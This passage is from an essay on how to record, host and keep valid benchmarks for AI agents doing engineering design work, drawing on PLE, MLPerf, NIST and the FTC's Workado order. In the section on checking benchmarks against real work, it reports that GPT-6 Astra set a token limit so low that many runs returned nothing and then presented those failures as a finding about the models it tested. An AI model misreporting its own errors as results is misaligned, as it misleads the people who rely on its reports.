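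Testers can also disagree about which constraints are hard. Suppose the code allows a voltage drop of 5%, but a client's specification limits it to 3%. If a cable has a 4% drop, one tester might treat the client's limit as hard and reject the schedule, while another might only deduct a few marks. If the benchmark records the source of each limit, a reader can see the disagreement and recalculate the pass rate.

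The record should give cost alongside the score, since a harness can change one without changing the other. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected from CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose digital agents, two harnesses running GPT-5.4 both scored 45.1%, but one cost about $0.70 per task and the other $1.00.

Several blocks in Every Eval Ever accept extra details as name-value pairs, so engineering testers could record these fields, such as the code edition or reviewer's licence, without a new database. They would first need to agree on the names. Otherwise, one tester might write "standard" and another "code_edition", and a search for one name would miss results recorded under the other.

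### A record for PLE's best result

The best result in *PLE* is useful for trying out the record because Google published more about it than most testers publish about their results. The table covers Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code.

| Field | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Google researchers, who also tested Google's own Gemini models | Google's investment in Anthropic |
| Model and harness | Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, Claude Code 2.1.296 | Dates of the runs, temperature, output limit |
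| Tasks and runs | 85 tasks, three runs each | Version numbers for the benchmark and graders |
| Score | 50.6% (runs of 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%) | Margin of error for a new set of tasks |
| Grader | Claude Opus 5.5 for rubrics, programs for most of the other checks | Agreement with engineers |
| Governing code | General types of source, such as federal criteria | Editions and jurisdictions for each task |
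| Units and tolerances | None | Both |
| Solver and tool versions | Harness version | Versions of the other software, digest of the environment |
| Simulation settings | None | Settings, or a note that they don't apply |
| Hard constraints | Labelled and traced to a source in agent-built tasks; 41.3% of items met all of them | The full list, and a similar figure for the 44 engineer-written tasks |
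| Input documents | About 61 files per task, including outdated revisions | List of files and revisions |
| Deliverable format | 249 files in all, with a breakdown by type | Required contents for each task |
| Human interventions | None during the runs | Nothing |
| Failures by severity | 11 of 255 runs scored zero; 48 of 85 tasks averaged below 50% | Counts of unsafe, repairable and cosmetic faults |
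| Cost and time | $17.18, 27.0 million tokens and 63 minutes per task | Time an engineer would need to check the work |
| Reviewer qualifications | Practising engineers hired through Mercor | Their number, experience and, for agent-built tasks, disciplines |

Some of this information exists but is private. The 29 tasks that Google plans to release should fill in many of the gaps for their part of the benchmark. Other details, such as agreement with engineers, may never have been measured. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a blank cell. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) notes that "not reported" may mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer kept the result private or left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test did not apply. An engineering record should therefore replace blanks with "not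 applicable", "not measured" or "withheld", and give a reason for anything withheld.

Mercor recruited civil, electrical and mechanical engineers for the engineer-written tasks, but *PLE* does not give the disciplines of the engineers who checked the agent-built ones. This omission matters most for the ten structural tasks, all of which agents built, because a reader can't tell whether a structural engineer checked them.

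A standard benchmark would also have to record failures in more detail. Across all the models in PLE, 23.2% of runs scored zero. About a quarter of these runs ended without a gradable deliverable, and 70.4% produced files that the grader scored at zero, a failure that is harder for a firm to spot. The paper does not break down Opus 5.5's 11 zero scores in this way.

### Two scores for the same work

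The record has to name the judge, because the same deliverables can score differently under a different judge. When Google had Claude Opus 5 regrade the deliverables that Opus 5.5 had produced, the overall scores rose by an average of 2.1 points. With that increase, the deliverables that scored 50.6% would score about 52.7%.

If a laboratory reports that its new model scored 52.7% on PLE but doesn't name the judge, readers can't tell whether the model is better than Opus 5.5 or did equally good work that was graded more leniently. The choice of judge could change a score by nearly as much as Opus 5.5's 2.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

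Chance could also explain a gap of this size, but a reader can estimate its effect. Correcting for an unknown judge would require someone to grade both sets of deliverables again with the same judge, which is possible only if the laboratory has kept and shared its files.

### A complete record of a poor test

A tester could fill in every field of the record and still have a bad test. Suppose the British firm tests only ordinary circuits, with all the facts typed into the request, and records the edition of BS 7671, every software version and the reviewer's licence. Another firm could repeat the test and get the same high score, but neither firm would learn whether the agent notices when two drawings conflict.

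The record's list of input documents makes this weakness easier to find. It shows that each task has only one document, so a reader can conclude that the test doesn't support a claim about project folders. Without the list, the reader might assume that a "cable schedule benchmark" resembles the real job.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi make the same distinction. In their audit, a paper could get full marks despite using the wrong benchmark for its question, and a paper describing careful work could get a low mark. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so their cards have no grades or pass marks. An engineering benchmark should not grade its records for completeness either, because a "complete record" badge would probably end up in advertisements, where few buyers would know that it covers only the paperwork.

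A record can't prove that its contents are true or that the tester reported every run. Someone other than the tester has to check both, for example by comparing the record with the original logs.

### The cost of keeping records

Reuel and colleagues say that developers have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, partly because it repeats work already done for other reports. Software can do much of the recording instead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote about 30 lines of code for each of two open-source agent programs to save a record at the end of every run. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three common testing programs.

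An engineering record also needs some fields that software can't easily fill in, such as the reason a constraint is hard. Most of these describe the task rather than the run, so the tester can fill them in once and reuse them for every model tested later. If the British firm's engineers spend 15 minutes on each of the 40 tasks, the work will take ten hours and cost $1,000 at $100 an hour, about 1.4% of the $73,132 the firm planned to spend on preparing the tasks.

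Classifying faults by severity takes longer because someone has to do it for every failed deliverable. An engineer reviewing the work has to judge severity anyway, so most of the extra effort is writing it down. If a program does all the grading, whoever writes it can assign a severity to each check in advance.

### Protecting confidential material

Confidentiality is a stronger objection than cost. A client may not allow the firm to publish its drawings, a vendor may want to keep its harness instructions secret, and publishing the tasks would let later models train on them.

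Reed and colleagues suggest several compromises that would also work for engineering. A tester can publish one example task, with sensitive details removed if necessary, and keep the rest private. The tester can also show the full details to an independent third party, who publicly confirms that the test followed good practice. STREAM accepts this confirmation in place of a detail that the company withholds for security reasons.

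The firm can keep its drawings private and publish a digest of each one. If it later shows the drawings to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the digests and confirm that nobody has replaced a drawing since the test. The public cannot judge from a digest whether a drawing was realistic, so the firm should still publish an example.

Vendors rarely have good reason to withhold the edition of a public standard, the number of tasks, the amount of human help or the number of unsafe designs, because these facts reveal little about a client's building. A vendor that withholds them is probably trying to protect its sales more than its customers' confidential information.

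### A minimum record

A standard that demands every field may get few entries, while one that demands almost nothing will fill up with bare scores, as happened with the optional fields in Every Eval Ever. A reasonable minimum for an engineering result would be:

- the tester, and any ties to the model's developer or the benchmark's makers
- the exact model, harness version, reasoning effort and dates of the runs
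- the benchmark version and the number of tasks and attempts, including failed attempts
- the governing code and edition, with units and tolerances
- the tools and their versions, with simulation settings where they apply
- the grader's version, any model judge, and the qualifications of any human reviewers
- all human help
- the average score, its margin of error, and the share of deliverables that met every hard constraint
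- the number of unsafe deliverables, and how many of those the agent reported as finished without a warning
- the cost and time per attempt, including any checking by engineers

The list leaves out individual answers and full input documents because confidentiality often prevents testers from publishing them. Testers should still keep both, since they may need them to explain a surprising score or regrade the work. They should also record temperature and output limits when they can set them.

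*PLE* already includes much of this minimum. Google would mainly need to disclose its investment in Anthropic and add the dates, version numbers, code editions, tolerances, margin of error, reviewer details and counts of unsafe work. OpenAI's September video of a circuit-board layout would need far more, starting with the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

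## Who runs a shared benchmark and how it stays valid

Testers can compare their evaluation records only if they ran the same benchmark. Someone has to own that benchmark, pay for its tasks and replace them as models improve. At the average rates Google paid, engineers' work on the 85 tasks in *PLE* came to about $335,000. Replacing a third of the tasks each year would cost roughly another $112,000 a year, plus staff and computing.

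### Six possible hosts

A good host would know the field, have steady funding and access to real projects, and gain nothing from any particular result. None of the candidates in the table meets all four criteria, though the ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

| Host | Expertise | Money | Independence | Access to real projects | Existing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Strong on models, can hire engineers | Ample | Weak, since its own models compete | Through paid contractors | Google's *PLE* |
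| Tool vendor | Strong in its own part of the field | Moderate | Weak, since results can favour its product | Customers' designs, if they agree | EEBench, from the makers of atopile |
| University group | Strong on method, mixed on practice | Short grants | Fairly strong | Poor | EngDesign, by Guo and colleagues |
| Industry consortium | Strong, from its members | Members' fees | Rivals check one another, but outsiders have little say | Good if engineering firms join | MLPerf, for computing hardware |
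| Professional society | Strongest on codes and practice | Modest | Strong towards vendors, less so towards its own members | Good, through members | None evident |
| Government institute | Strong on measurement | Public funds | Strong | Limited | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation |

Google ranked a Claude model above its own Gemini in its *PLE* results, which suggests that a developer can report fairly, though Google also has a stake in Anthropic. A harder problem is that a developer's staff can see the private tasks, and outsiders can't confirm that those tasks stay out of its training data.

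University groups have less to sell, but they can also have conflicts of interest. Akhtar and colleagues, a research coalition that studied benchmark saturation, disclose that some members had contributed to models or evaluations in the study. Funding is probably the bigger problem, because a benchmark can lose its maintainers when a grant ends or a student graduates.

A professional society could recruit licensed engineers as graders and would know which code requirements matter. But its members compete with the models for work, so they might grade harshly. Blind grading, with some engineers' work mixed in, would help.

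NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July (NIST, 2026). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on data the models haven't seen. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none involves engineering design. NIST says that, as a neutral party, it tests only the systems their owners submit. This protects its neutrality, but vendors that expect a bad result can choose not to take part.

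Hosts can also work together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI published with NIST's AI centre. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised data partners on GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design and hardware design. Partners are a good source of realistic tasks, but GDPx averages only about 19 tasks per domain. With that many tasks, a 50% pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

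A professional society could set the acceptance criteria and recruit the graders, and a university or government institute could hold the private tasks and run the models on them. A consortium of engineering firms and model companies could fund both.

### How MLPerf works

MLPerf measures how fast computers train AI models or run them. Its results come out in numbered rounds, such as the November 2025 round in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). The consortium behind it, MLCommons, had a detailed procedure in its rules as of May 2024:

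1. A company registers at least eight weeks before the deadline.
2. It runs the benchmark on its own machines and submits its code, scripts, logs and a description of the system.
3. It reviews at least one other company's entry. Any objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.
4. A committee settles the objections by consensus if it can. Otherwise each submitting company gets one vote.
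5. Companies correct their entries or withdraw them.
6. MLCommons publishes all the results at once, along with the code.

The review takes about three weeks. Companies may even vote on objections to their own entries. MLCommons calls this "balance of interests" because their competitors are on the committee too.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that every entry in MLPerf's Closed division must use the same AI model as the reference version, so differences in speed come from the hardware and the software running the model. The Open division allows a different model or retraining.

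MLPerf also categorises systems by whether customers can get them. A company can enter a system that isn't on sale yet as a "preview", but must later submit the finished product and do at least as well, allowing for noise. Otherwise MLPerf marks the preview result invalid.

### What would carry over to engineering

The two divisions would suit engineering. A closed division could require every company to use the same harness, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, while an open division could let each company use its best setup and describe it. Claude Fable 5.2's two BenchCAD scores, which come from different harnesses, would then appear in separate tables.

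A rule like the preview rule would also be useful, because OpenAI would then have to match its unreleased model's BenchCAD score with a model customers can use, or lose the result.

MLPerf lets companies run the test themselves, but that would not work for a language-model benchmark. Knowing an MLPerf task in advance gives a company little advantage in the Closed division, because every entrant has to run the same model. Contamination can raise a language model's score a lot, so the host has to keep some tasks private and run the models itself.

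Competitors could review only part of the work. They can check a log for forbidden tools, but no one can tell from code alone whether a bracket is easy enough to manufacture. In MLPerf, only submitting companies vote, except to break ties. In engineering, the same rule would let model companies decide what counts as an unsafe cable, so practising engineers and the firms that employ them should also have votes.

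An engineering benchmark should also be stricter than MLPerf about withdrawals. Companies that submit to MLPerf see a summary of everyone's results on the day of the deadline and can still withdraw their own more than two weeks later. With capability claims, this would again let companies report only their successes. The host should at least publish the names of withdrawn entries.

MLPerf aims for two rounds a year for each type of test, which is slow given how often new language models appear. A host that runs the tests itself could add models as they are released.

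### Public tasks, private tasks and versions

Public tasks let buyers see what a benchmark involves and let outsiders find mistakes in it. A host that also keeps private tasks can compare a model's scores on the two sets. If a new model gains 15 points on the public tasks and 3 on the private ones, its training data probably included the public tasks or something close to them.

This check needs more tasks than most engineering benchmarks have. In *PLE*, for example, the two sets would have 29 and 56 tasks. If these were pass-or-fail tasks of equal difficulty and a model passed about half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between its pass rates on the two sets.

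Any change that can affect scores, including a change of grader or model judge, should get a new version number. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between versions that MLCommons has declared compatible. They also require anyone who publishes a comparison to point out differences in version, division and MLCommons verification status.

A host can link incompatible versions by rerunning a few older models on the new version. Suppose model A scored 50% on version 1 and 42% on version 2, and the newer model B scores 55% on version 2. B improves on A by 13 points on version 2, but comparing B's score with A's version 1 score would show an improvement of only five points.

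### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by comparing the best score on a benchmark with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to separate. It counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. The standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks, so 100 tasks count as 10, to keep huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis.

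Suppose the best model scores 95% on 100 tasks and the fifth-best scores 90%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 10 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.117, so R is about 0.43 and the index is 0.83, which is high. With the same scores on 10,000 tasks, the index would be 0.16.

A benchmark's age and its number of tasks predicted saturation best. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend alone could be due to chance. Private benchmarks resisted saturation no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. The finding makes sense, though, because keeping tasks private can stop models from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the work.

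All 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were text-only, and their saturation index needs careful interpretation on small engineering tests. If the top five models score between 40% and 51% on 85 tasks, the index is about 0.80, although even the best model misses about half the marks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when scores are still well below the ceiling, but the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling.

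When the leading models are indistinguishable on a benchmark, its host should compare them with the human baseline. If they do about as well as qualified engineers, the host can stop using the benchmark to rank models. It can still use the old tasks as a minimum standard, since a buyer would want to know if a new model failed them. If the models do far worse than the engineers, the host should keep the benchmark and add more tasks.

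### Correcting faulty tasks

When someone reports a faulty task, two engineers should examine it without knowing which models passed. The host can regrade every model's saved deliverables if the fault is in the grader, but the models have to do the task again if the fault is in the project folder. The host should then publish the corrected scores under a new version number and keep the old ones available.

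MLPerf's committee may waive a fault that changes an entry's performance by less than 2% and doesn't meaningfully affect the ranking. After publication, members can challenge a result if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. An engineering benchmark shouldn't apply such thresholds to faults that affect safety. If a task's grader passes undersized cables, the host should correct it immediately, even though one faulty task in 85 can change a score by at most 1.2 points.

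### Checking a benchmark against real work

Even a benchmark without errors can be a poor guide to a model's usefulness at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on the real tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

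A buyer who relied on the index would have considered the two models interchangeable. The percentages are also easy to misread. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% means the work met 65% of the criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every such deliverable from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

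In that earlier round, published in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. If Epoch kept the same tasks and grading, the new Astra did not improve on that score, while Fable gained 17 points.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence about engineering. The graders work for Epoch and may prefer its usual style. Epoch also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of the original work models can do, so a host should publish a list of the tasks it has removed.

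The Remote Labor Index is closer to engineering because its freelance projects include computer-aided design and architecture. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judged Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. Fable 5 averaged 34.9% on *PLE*. Partial credit probably explains some of the gap, though the tasks also differ. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% on the index for Fable 5.2.

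An engineering host could run a similar check each year. Several firms would supply recent jobs, and their engineers would blind-grade work by both models and people. The host could then compare the engineers' ranking of the models with the benchmark's. Six models are too few for much confidence, since two unrelated rankings of six would have a rank correlation of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

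The host should also compare the levels of benchmark scores and acceptance rates on real jobs. If models that score 80% on the benchmark produce acceptable work on only 45% of real jobs, buyers need to know. If benchmark scores rise for a year while acceptance on real jobs stays flat, developers may be training for the test, and the host should replace tasks even if the benchmark is far from saturated.

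### What official bodies require

NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary. Its January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version. It has continued to issue other drafts, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much better people do something with AI than without it, so this draft may suit engineering firms that plan to have an engineer work with the AI.

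In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a document on practices for automated evaluations. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft, for problems specific to testing agents.

Advertising law binds companies. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed an order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the National Law Review, Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of writing, when its model had learned to classify only academic text.

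The order, now final, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify customers. CyberScoop reports that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

An engineering vendor could make a similar mistake by advertising that its agent handles whole projects when its evidence comes from textbook questions. But the Workado order doesn't name a benchmark that would count as good evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standards for such evidence as still developing.

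| Rule or document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Nobody |
| NAAIMES practices | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |
| MLPerf rules | Conditions of taking part | Companies that submit results or use the MLPerf name |
| Workado order | Binding | Workado |
| US law against deceptive advertising | Binding | Companies that advertise in the United States |

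A buyer can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. The British firm could require its vendor to follow NIST's draft when testing, to supply the evaluation record, and to refund part of the price if fewer than an agreed share of cable schedules pass the engineers' review.
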